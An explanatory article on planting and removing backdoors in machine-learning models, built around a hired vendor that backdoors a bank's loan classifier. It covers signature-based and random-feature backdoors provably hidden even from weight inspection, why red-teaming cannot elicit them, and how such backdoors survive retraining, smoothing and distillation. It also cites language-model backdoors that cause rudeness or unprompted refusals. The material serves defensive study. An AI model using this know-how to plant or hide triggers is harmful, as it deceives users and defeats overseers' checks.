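# Backdoors built to survive retraining, smoothing and distillation

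## What is a backdoor, and how can one be removed without being found?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has planted in it and that appears only on inputs they choose. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The trigger is the feature of an input, or the change to it, that sets off the behaviour, such as a coloured patch on a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a small alteration in a row of figures. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) dates the surge of research on backdoors to 2017. That year, one group trained a classifier of handwritten digits to assign a chosen label to images with a small square in the corner. The square produced that label more than 99% of the time, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary digits.

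The problem has grown with the trade in models. Most organisations buy, download or adapt a large model rather than train one from scratch, and they rarely see the data or the training run behind it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on backdoors, which it calls "trojans". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme's test team built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, so that research teams could try out their defences.

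A defender can search a model for a backdoor, or skip the search and apply a treatment that should destroy any backdoor present. Three common treatments are training the model further, averaging its answers over noisy inputs, and copying its behaviour into a new model. Attackers have responded by designing backdoors to survive all three.

### The loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that lacks the expertise to train a loan classifier and hires an outside company, Snoogle, to do it. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank can test it on past applications that it has held back, and a good classifier will pass, but these tests reveal nothing about inputs that hardly ever occur. Snoogle can build the classifier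 so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that makes the change for them.

The formal definition has two algorithms. One trains the classifier *h* and returns a secret along with it, the backdoor key. The other, Activate, takes an application *x* and the key and returns an altered application *x′* such that

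‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ  and  h(x′) = −h(x).

Here +1 and −1 stand for approval and refusal, and γ limits how far the altered application may be from the original. The definition allows a different alteration for each customer. Anyone who learns a fixed trigger, such as a patch or phrase, can use it. But Activate may use a key to compute a different change for each application, and a customer who has bought one cleaned profile may then be unable to clean another.

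Models without backdoors also make mistakes when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to an input. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they resemble backdoors closely enough that a test can fail to tell the two apart. Adversarial examples exist without anyone planting them, and in principle anybody can search for one, whereas a backdoor is planted for whoever holds its secret. Reese and colleagues add a middle case, the "natural trojan", which is a shortcut that a model learned from its training data without anyone planting it, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An outsider could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger.

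Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. To measure Snoogle's attack success rate, one could take 1,000 applications that the classifier refuses, run each through Activate, and count how many the classifier then approves. If it approves 950, the rate is 95%. The test uses only refused applications because approving one that would have been approved anyway doesn't show that the trigger worked. Snoogle needs both numbers to be high, because a classifier with poor clean accuracy would fail the bank's checks.

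When a backdoored model writes text, researchers have to decide which outputs count as a success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer to a harmful request that the model should have refused. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses backdoors that make some models rude and others refuse requests without reason. It uses another language model to judge each answer because human judging is costly and subjective. Success rates from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

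### Three attackers

The danger to the bank depends on what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker controls only some of the data. For instance, a loan broker could slip doctored records into the archive that the bank later uses to train its own classifier. This is called poisoning. In the crude version, the broker also falsifies the outcome attached to each record. A "clean-label" attack uses only outcomes that a human checker would accept. The broker doesn't control the training run, so either attack works only if the bank's training method picks up the pattern.

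Snoogle is a stronger attacker because it runs the training. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term "model poisoning" for attackers who interfere with the training procedure, and warn that the literature often uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack. The distinction matters a good deal for whether a backdoor survives, because an attacker in Snoogle's position can change the quantity that training minimises. As Gao and colleagues point out, such an attacker can therefore train the model to evade known defences while it learns its ordinary task.

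A third attacker writes the model's weights (the numbers that training would normally set) or its architecture (the layout of its computations). Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that directly alters selected weights of a finished language model and needs far fewer examples than retraining. In tests on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its attack success was often near 100%, with a negligible drop in performance on ordinary tasks. Changes to the architecture are easier to notice, provided the buyer compares the layout with the published design and asks about any deviation. TrojAI left these changes aside because a buyer can check for them this way.

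Gao and colleagues describe attackers who flip bits of a model's weights in memory while the model is running. Retraining or distilling the model before deployment would not stop this attack, because it happens afterward.

### Giving up the search

Detection is the more natural goal, because a bank that knows its classifier has a backdoor can reject the classifier, sue Snoogle and find another supplier. Detection also helps with removal. Gao and colleagues judge that removal is usually more efficient after a backdoor has been found than when no one knows whether there is one.

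The search for a backdoor can fail, and in some cases it must. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish between black-box access, where a defender can only query the model, and white-box access, where the defender can also read its weights and structure. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, even with white-box access. The proofs cover particular kinds of simple network.

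Practical experience also gives reasons to doubt that backdoors can be found reliably. The TrojAI teams relied mainly on two search methods. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast but much less effective on large models. Inferring a likely trigger from a model's behaviour was more effective but needed far more computation. The teams had trouble with false alarms throughout, because a badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two categories can look much like a backdoored one. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, which have an enormous range of possible inputs.

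An oblivious defence is a treatment that the defender applies to a model or its inputs without first establishing whether a backdoor exists. Gao and colleagues had the idea in 2020 and called it "blind" removal. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing hands with soap, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. The paper also gives treatments with proofs for some kinds of task.

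The comparison is too favorable to the common treatments, which have no such proofs. Reese and colleagues hold that mitigation always lowers accuracy on clean inputs to some degree, so treating a clean model damages it for no benefit. Treating a backdoored model may still leave some of the backdoor in place. A treatment also has to be cheaper than training a new model from scratch, or the bank might as well have done without Snoogle.

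### What the three treatments do

Retraining means any further gradient-based training of the received model, usually fine-tuning on clean data. The bank runs a batch of loan records it trusts through Snoogle's classifier and measures the error. It then uses the gradient to find which way to change each weight to reduce that error, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. The bank needs access to the weights and a supply of trustworthy records to do this.

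None of those records contains the trigger, so the error never includes a penalty for the backdoor. The treatment can remove the backdoor only as a side effect, if the new gradients happen to reach the weights that carry it and move them far enough.

Reese and colleagues describe SEAM, a method that first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its wanted ability and the backdoor, then restores the wanted ability with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. Another method, ETF-FT, overwrites the final layer with fixed values and fine-tunes everything before it. Both methods work only if the clean examples bring back the useful behaviour without the backdoor.

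Smoothing leaves the weights unchanged and requires only black-box access to the classifier. When an application arrives, the bank makes copies of it, adds random noise to each (a little more income here, a slightly smaller loan there), and queries the classifier on all of them. It then acts on the average or majority answer.

Smoothing is meant to hide a small trigger in noise. If the noise is much larger than the difference between *x* and *x′*, the noisy copies of the original application and those of the doctored one look nearly the same as sets, and so their average answers are nearly the same. But noise on that scale also blurs real differences between customers, and decisions get worse as it grows. Smoothing therefore depends on the trigger being small, or fragile enough to break under noise the bank can tolerate. In their 2022 paper analysing the method, Goldwasser and colleagues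 stress that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger or sturdier change.

The 2024 paper adds a different objection. Smoothing guards against sudden changes in the answer between neighbouring inputs, but Snoogle may not need such a change. It could corrupt the answers for a favoured customer's application and every application close to it. This would barely affect the classifier's overall accuracy, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. All the noisy copies of the customer's application would then fall inside the corrupted region, so their average answer would be corrupted too.

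In distillation, the bank replaces the suspect model with a new one trained to reproduce its outputs. The new model, called the student, starts with weights that Snoogle has never modified. The bank runs Snoogle's classifier, the teacher, on a collection of applications called the transfer set and records its verdict on each one. It can also record the teacher's confidence if the teacher outputs one. The bank then trains the student to reproduce these outputs and puts it into service. This requires only black-box access to the teacher, but the bank has to pay for a training run.

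The student learns from the teacher's answers and receives none of its weights. The defence relies on the transfer set containing no triggered applications, so that the student never sees the behaviour it is not supposed to copy. That is plausible if the bank draws the applications from its own files and the trigger almost never occurs by chance. It is much less plausible if Snoogle supplies the applications. The defence also implicitly assumes that the backdoor does not affect the teacher's answers to ordinary customers.

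The term "distillation" is also used more loosely. Reese and colleagues mention a method in which a teacher model guides the student's fine-tuning on clean inputs. It neutralised backdoors using 5% of the clean training data. When the student is an existing model rather than a new one, the method is more like retraining.

### Measuring survival

Persistence is the survival of a backdoor through a stated treatment. Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate (ASR) after the treatment. If δ turns model *M* into the treated model δ(*M*), persistence under δ is ASR(δ(*M*)). Because persistence depends on δ, calling a backdoor "persistent" without naming the treatment conveys little. Their review covers 65 papers on poisoning language models, including 35 on persistence against defences and 23 on persistence through fine-tuning.

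The attack success rate beforehand has to stand next to the one afterwards. A rate of 40% after retraining means one thing if it began at 98% and another if it began at 45%. Clean accuracy belongs there too, since anyone can destroy a backdoor by destroying the model. TrojAI combined the four numbers into a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

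For language models the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A perfect treatment scores 1.

However, separate figures for attack success and clean accuracy are more useful than a single Fidelity score, because very different results can have the same score. Suppose Snoogle's classifier starts with 98% attack success and 90% clean accuracy (invented figures). One treatment cuts attack success to 49% and doesn't change accuracy. Another removes the backdoor entirely but lowers accuracy to 45%. Both have a Fidelity of 0.5. After the first treatment, Snoogle's service still works for half its customers, while the second leaves the bank with a classifier that may do worse than a coin toss.

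A removal test should also apply the same treatment to a clean model, to measure how much ability the treatment removes when there is no backdoor. TrojAI did this in its removal rounds. The evaluators handed over models without saying which were backdoored, and scored the clean ones only on how much ability they kept. A clean model also provides a baseline for attack success. If a clean classifier, after the same retraining, approves 8% of the doctored applications through ordinary error, then a rate of 8% in Snoogle's treated classifier is no evidence that the backdoor survived.

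How much a test shows also depends on what the attacker knew. If a treatment removes a backdoor whose designer had never heard of it, the test was easy, because later designers will know about the treatment. If an attacker tuned a backdoor against the exact treatment and it survived, the result shows only that survival is possible under those conditions. A bank that kept its noise level or retraining data secret might do better. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which is more than someone like the loan broker is likely to know.

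Success against one attack doesn't guarantee success against another. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds that existing defences for language models work unevenly across types of attack. It also finds systematic differences inside the models between backdoors planted with false labels and those planted with correct ones. A bank that has seen a treatment defeat the broker's falsified records still doesn't know how well it works against his correctly labelled ones, or against Snoogle.

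## How can a trigger stay hidden from someone who holds the weights?

Suppose the bank has every weight of Snoogle's classifier and a team that can run any test. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues described two backdoors that could still defeat the team. With the first, the team may see the backdoor's mechanism but can't work out how to trigger it. With the second, the weights look exactly like honest ones. Both are easier to follow after a simpler construction from the same paper, which lacks both protections.

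### A backdoor with a checksum

A checksum is a short calculation on a piece of data whose result should match a fixed value. Banks use one to catch mistyped card numbers. Snoogle can use one to recognise its own customers.

To the network, an application is a long list of numbers, some positive and some negative. Snoogle splits the list into *n* blocks and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each block. The network counts how many numbers in a block are zero or above and computes the block's parity, which is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The backdoor fires only if every block's parity matches its secret bit. The network then replaces its ordinary verdict with the sign of one particular number in the list. The holder of the secret can choose that sign.

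Here is an invented case with nine numbers in three blocks.

| Block | Signs | Numbers at or above zero | Parity | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + − + | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | + + − | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | − − + | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Block 1 doesn't match, so the customer gets the ordinary verdict. Reversing any one sign in block 1 makes its count odd, and the backdoor fires. For someone who doesn't know the secret bits, each block has a 1/2 chance of matching, so a given application has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of setting off the backdoor. A bank that tested a few dozen applications would soon trigger it.

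With *n* blocks, the chance is 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 blocks, that is about one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an *n* of around 2,048, which makes the chance less than one in 10⁶¹⁶. The holder's work grows far more slowly, because *n* + 1 sign changes are always enough, one for each block and one to choose the verdict. The input must contain many more than *n* numbers, so a photograph is long enough but a loan form with five fields is not.

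No realistic amount of testing by query would reveal this backdoor, but reading the weights would. Snoogle has to build the parity counts out of artificial neurons, put them beside the original network, and add a switch that chooses between the two outputs. Someone who traces the connections can see which numbers feed which block and read off the secret bits. They then know the classifier has a backdoor and can use it themselves. A large enough collection of triggered applications would also reveal the secret, because all of them satisfy the same *n* parity conditions.

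### What "undetectable" means

Researchers used to call backdoors undetectable when existing defences missed them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the earliest definition of a neural-network backdoor was informal and gave no guarantee on this point. Goldwasser and colleagues supplied one by comparing two training procedures, an honest one that produces a classifier *h* and a dishonest one that produces *h̃*. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *A* satisfies

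|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

The test outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, where *n* is the level of security. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. A test that tosses a coin outputs 1 half the time for both kinds of classifier, so the difference is zero. If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient test does noticeably better than the coin toss.

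A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with white-box access. The checksum backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

Either version guarantees that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would reveal the backdoor. Neither rules out detection by someone with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. Both also depend on which honest training procedure serves as the comparison, because an extra circuit is suspicious only if that procedure would not have produced it.

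### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Anyone who can check the checksum can also satisfy it, because both tasks use the same secret bits. Digital signatures separate these tasks. For example, a phone can use a signature to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer, but it can't produce a valid signature itself.

A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a verification key that the owner can publish. The Sign algorithm uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits specific to one message. The Verify algorithm uses the verification key to accept or reject a message and its signature. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a signature that Verify accepts for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to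 compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that they exist.

Snoogle takes any finished classifier *h* and treats each application as a string of bits with three parts, (w, y, σ). Nearly all of the application is in *w*. The single bit *y* and the *n* bits of σ sit where a change attracts little notice, such as the last digits of the figures. The backdoored classifier follows two rules:

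h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ  if Verify accepts σ as a signature of (w, y);

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ)  otherwise.

An ordinary application has ordinary data in those last bits, so Verify rejects it and the customer gets *h*'s verdict. For a paying customer, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs (w, 0), and writes the signature over σ. Verify now accepts, and the output is (−1)⁰ = +1, an approval. The change affects at most *n* + 1 bits. The next customer has a different *w*, so they need a different signature. Random noise would invalidate a plain signature, although Snoogle can build in some tolerance to it.

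Suppose someone finds an application on which *h̃* and *h* disagree. The two classifiers can disagree only where Verify accepts, so σ must be a valid signature of (w, y), and the finder has forged it. Any efficient method of finding such applications would therefore break the signature scheme. A forger could build a stranger's verification key into a classifier, run the method on it, and read the forged signature off the result. The argument holds even if the method reads every weight, because building the classifier requires only the verification key.

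### Why searching for the trigger fails

This proof has serious consequences for elicitation, the search for an input that makes hidden behaviour appear. In red-teaming, a common form of elicitation, people or programs try many inputs in the hope of provoking bad behaviour. To trigger a signature backdoor this way, they would in effect have to guess a valid signature.

Gradient search is a more systematic method that starts from an ordinary input and uses the weights to calculate which small changes would push the output in a chosen direction. This works when a partly correct input changes the output slightly, but Verify rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one. The proof also covers every other efficient search method, including any not yet invented, because finding a trigger would amount to forging a signature.

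Comparing the model's answers with the original classifier's doesn't help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that someone who can query both *h* and *h̃* cannot efficiently find even one input where they differ. So even a long, clean red-teaming record is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

Inspecting the weights is more promising because, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the verification logic stays explicit in them and is easy to find. A bank that found this circuit could remove it, which is safer than retraining, since retraining tends to leave such a circuit unchanged. The bank could also keep the circuit and use it to flag signed applications as they arrive, since anyone with the verification key can recognise them.

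Snoogle can try to make the circuit less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version in which the whole check fits into four layers, one of which uses sine functions to do arithmetic with remainders, so a classifier that already has four layers would not become deeper. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network, but they have no proof that it would pass inspection. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that language models can also have a trigger that nobody can find, even though somebody might find the circuit.

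### Copying a trigger

A customer with several cleaned profiles might try to learn from them how to clean others. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make more of them.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who lack the backdoor key. A "buyer" has the classifier and can send applications to Activate and collect the triggered versions. An "outsider" has only the classifier. Each tries to produce two applications that are close together but get opposite verdicts. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every buyer, there is an outsider whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

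The definition compares the buyer with an outsider because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples that either could find, so a rule that nobody may ever find a new pair would be impossible to satisfy. The definition also bars the buyer from submitting a triggered application they bought. Otherwise, the buyer could pair it with a slightly different one that the classifier refuses and present the pair as a discovery.

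The signature backdoor meets this definition because the outsider can imitate the buyer. The outsider generates a fresh pair of keys and puts the new verification key into a copy of the classifier. They can then sign applications for that copy, produce all the examples the buyer would have purchased, and run the buyer's method on them. The new pair it returns cannot rely on a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on Snoogle's classifier. The purchases therefore gave the buyer no advantage.

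### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For a backdoor to be provably undetectable to someone inspecting the weights, Snoogle must build it only from parts that an honest classifier would also have. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to plant such a backdoor in classifiers trained with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 to approximate more computationally demanding classifiers with less computation.

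The method passes an application *x* through *m* random features and takes a weighted vote:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying each number in *x* by the matching number in *gᵢ* and adding the results. The numbers in *gᵢ* come at random from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and *bᵢ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the voting weights *wᵢ* and never changes *gᵢ* or *bᵢ*. Nobody expects a reason for any particular value in a list of random numbers, so the list is a good place to hide a trigger.

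Snoogle chooses a backdoor key *k*, a list as long as the application and mostly zeros. It then draws every *gᵢ* so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, it adds *k* to the application:

φᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

A cosine repeats after a full turn of 2π and changes sign after half a turn. Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, so that the feature equals about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 3.5, adding *k* advances the cosine's angle by three and a half turns, and the feature becomes about −0.81. Every other feature also changes sign, so the total vote does too, whatever the trained weights are, and a refusal becomes an approval.

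The match with half-integers is imperfect, so each feature is slightly off. The error in the total can grow with the square root of *m*, so an application whose vote was almost tied may not flip. The proof assumes that no valid application comes too close to a tie.

Snoogle tampers only with the draw of the random numbers. It can otherwise follow the agreed training method on the data the bank specified, and it can even show the bank the random numbers afterwards.

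Each *gᵢ* can be pictured as a point in space. In the direction of *k*, the points bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why researchers call the pattern "Gaussian pancakes". In directions at right angles to *k*, they form the same round cloud as ordinary random numbers. Anyone who knew the direction of *k* would see the layers at once, but to anyone else the points look random, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

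Telling the layers from an honest cloud is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would let a quantum computer efficiently solve certain problems about the shortest vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently when the dimension is large, and have built new encryption methods on that belief.

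White-box undetectability follows from this. Suppose some test could tell Snoogle's classifiers from honest ones. Someone with a set of *gᵢ* of unknown origin could run the honest training method on them, apply the test to the finished classifier, and learn whether the points lay in layers, which would give them a way to solve the lattice problems. The proof covers every efficient test, including the spectral methods that earlier defences used, which look for directions where data vary unusually.

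Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The random weights vary slightly more than they should in one secret direction. Adding the key makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the output over the threshold for approval. This version can only turn rejections into approvals, which is all that Snoogle's customers need. It assumes instead that no efficient algorithm can find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links.

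### How much the hidden key is worth

The 2022 paper contained no working version of the Fourier backdoor. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their backdoored classifier classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key flipped 87% of its classifications, and more than 99% once the researchers forced the products closer to half-integers. Six statistical checks of the weights and outputs showed no significant difference from a clean classifier.

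These results show that the mechanism works, but they give little evidence of how well it stays hidden. The checks were standard, and none involved actively searching for the key. The inputs had at most 128 numbers, and the key changed at most 40 of them. Collins and colleagues stress that the lattice argument applies as the dimensions grow, and that nobody has established that the problem is hard at the sizes they tried.

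They also tried a random fake key, which flipped 49% of verdicts. They treat this as chance level and as evidence that the real key is special. But it also suggests that the classifier's verdicts are very easy to change. A customer who could query it might need to try only about two random keys to get a different verdict.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa make a related theoretical criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can achieve with what the best efficient attacker can achieve without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. The Fourier backdoor's strength is below 1, so an efficient attacker without the key can outperform Snoogle.

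The same attack must also work on honestly trained classifiers of this type, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. Snoogle has therefore hidden a key in a classifier that was already easy to fool. The key is still convenient, since Snoogle can use one prepared change for every customer and never has to query the bank's system. But the claim that the key gives Snoogle an exclusive power is much weaker here than for a signature backdoor in an otherwise robust classifier.

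### What each backdoor gives away

The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy. Activate adds the same *k* to every application, so x′ − x = k. Suppose the bank refuses a customer, who pays Snoogle and comes back with a cleaned profile. The bank now has both versions and can subtract one from the other to get the key. It can then compute ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every feature and find that all the results are close to half-integers, which would almost never happen if the random numbers had been drawn honestly. A single pair is therefore enough to expose a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights alone could find. A customer who kept both versions could also recover the key and sell its use to others.

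Collins and colleagues suggest that repeated use of one offset could leave a pattern in the bank's records, even without a matching pair. The proof of undetectability covers the classifier but not its logs.

With the signature backdoor, the bank learns much less from a pair of applications. It gets one valid signature for one customer, which doesn't help it trigger the backdoor for anyone else. It might be suspicious that such a small change reversed the decision, but an ordinary adversarial example would look much the same. To confirm that there was a backdoor, the bank would have to find the verification circuit.

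The bank would need different precautions against the two backdoors. It could demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. This would rule out the signature circuit, which the agreed method would never produce, but not the Fourier backdoor, which requires only that Snoogle tamper with the random numbers. To prevent that, the bank would have to supply the numbers itself or generate them jointly with a group that includes at least one honest party. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. The bank would also have to specify the training method, and it hired Snoogle because it lacked that expertise.

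The signature backdoor works on any classifier, while the Fourier construction works only on networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed.

### Deeper networks

Most classifiers in use have many layers, all shaped by training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, identify a basic difficulty in extending the 2022 proofs to such models. Honest weights for random features are drawn from a normal distribution, but nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for trained weights, so it is unclear what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

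They solve this by creating a baseline for comparison. They add random noise to some of the weights of a finished image classifier, lightly enough that, under a condition they state, its answers don't change. The backdoored version has the same noise with a faint pattern added. They prove that telling the two apart is as hard as the problem that protects the ReLU backdoor. The guarantee therefore applies when a backdoored model is compared with a noisy clean one, not with the model its original developer released.

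On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could notice a loss near the top of that range, but it would not prove there was a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues obtain a stronger form of hiding in deep networks, where even a test with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by only a small margin. This margin shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The result requires that the first layer be random and fixed, and that later layers not stretch or squash distances too much.

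Their backdoor does the opposite of Snoogle's. The holder adds a secret list of +1s and −1s to the input, which changes every number in the input but barely changes the output. This could make an image-comparison system match two different images, but it could not turn a refusal into an approval. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that differ this much and give nearly the same output, so the strength is far above 1. But the holder adds the same list every time, so one observed pair would reveal it, as with the Fourier backdoor.

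In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. One approach is to obfuscate the signature circuit, which means scrambling it until nobody can recognise it, but they judged the standard guarantee for obfuscation too weak to achieve this on its own. Later researchers used obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in some neural networks, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical. It also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training would not produce.

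## Why can retraining leave a backdoor unchanged?

Retraining moves a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the model's error on the training data. Many weights in Snoogle's signature backdoor, which activates on any application with a valid digital signature, don't meet this condition. None of the bank's records has a valid signature, and the bank can't forge one, so the signature check rejects every record. Slightly changing a weight inside the check wouldn't alter that output.

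Suppose the check ends in a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. On a rejected application the unit might receive −1, and it outputs 0. After a small change to some weight earlier in the check, it might receive −0.99, and it still outputs 0. If *s* is the output of the check, *w* a weight inside it and *L* the bank's error, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂w = ∂L/∂s × 0 = 0.

The second factor is zero, so the product is zero even if the error depends heavily on *s*, which determines whether the backdoor overrides the ordinary output. Goldwasser and colleagues made this argument in 2022 for checks that end in a ReLU or a threshold gate and concluded that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient-based retraining.

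Meanwhile, the rest of the classifier learns as usual. The bank sees the classifier's error fall and its accuracy on new applications rise, and could easily conclude that retraining has removed the backdoor.

The argument holds only if the retraining data contains no signed applications. If the bank intercepts one and adds it to the records with the correct outcome, a refusal, the check accepts it and the ReLU receives a positive number. Gradients then reach the weights behind it, and retraining can start to weaken the backdoor.

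### Persistence to gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A network with weights *w* is persistent to gradient descent for a loss ℓ (the quantity that training minimises) if

∇ℓ(w) = 0.

The gradient ∇ℓ(w) is a list with one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Each step of gradient descent replaces w with w − η∇ℓ(w), where η is the step size. If the gradient is zero, the step leaves the weights unchanged, so the gradient is still zero at the next step, and further training never changes the weights.

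Requiring that gradient descent can't change a network is stricter than requiring that its backdoor still works after retraining. A network that gradient descent can't change keeps exactly the same attack success rate, but backdoors learned from examples often survive even when the weights around them change.

Goldwasser and colleagues then prove (Theorem 5.7) that any network *N* of depth *d* can be converted into a network *N′* of depth *d* + 1 that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss. The conversion takes time proportional to the size of *N*, and *N′* is only a constant factor larger.

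The construction puts three copies of *N* side by side and feeds all of them the same input. Each copy outputs 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. A final gate takes the majority by checking whether

1·v₁ + 1·v₂ + 1·v₃ ≥ 3/2,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three outputs.

| Outputs of the three copies | Sum | At least 3/2? | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | yes | approve |
| 0, 1, 1 (one copy altered) | 2 | yes | approve |
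| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no | refuse |
| 1, 0, 0 (one copy altered) | 1 | no | refuse |

The proof has two cases. If the weight belongs to one of the copies, changing it by any amount can alter only that copy's output. The sum can at most fall from 3 to 2 or rise from 0 to 1, so the verdict stays the same.

If the weight belongs to the final gate, all three copies still agree, so the sum before any change is 3 or 0. Moving the threshold from 3/2 to any other value between 0 and 3 still separates these two sums. Changing one of the multipliers from 1 to *c* makes the larger sum *c* + 2, which is at least 3/2 as long as *c* is at least −1/2. The smaller sum stays at 0 because every multiplier is applied to 0.

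Any single weight can therefore change by less than 3/2 without changing any decision. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is zero on every input, so by the chain rule the derivative of any loss computed from the outputs is zero too. This argument requires no assumption about the data, unlike the one about the signature check. Even if the bank retrained *N′* on signed applications labeled with the correct outcomes, the network would stay the same.

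*N′* can't learn anything, which is a drawback for Snoogle. Under the theorem, retraining changes neither the wanted behaviour nor the backdoor, so the bank's error would stay the same throughout training. Anyone who plots the error would notice. The plain signature backdoor is less conspicuous because only the check stays fixed.

### What the three copies add

A gate with a hard threshold outputs only 0 or 1. If its input is 2.3 and its threshold is 2, a tiny change to a weight leaves the output at 1, so the derivative is zero. This holds unless an input is exactly at the threshold. Even a single copy of a network that ends in such a gate would therefore be persistent for almost any weights, so the theorem looks nearly trivial.

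The three copies remove the exceptions, since the verdict stays fixed even if an input sits exactly on a threshold inside one copy. Moving one weight far enough can flip the verdict of a single copy, but no change to one weight inside a copy, however large, can flip the verdict of *N′*. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that computing the derivatives numerically, by changing a weight slightly and measuring the effect, should therefore also give zero.

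Most networks that people train by gradient descent don't have hard thresholds, because a network with them would never learn. So the theorem's practical value depends on what happens under other conditions, which it doesn't cover. The answers that follow come from analyzing the construction, not from experiments.

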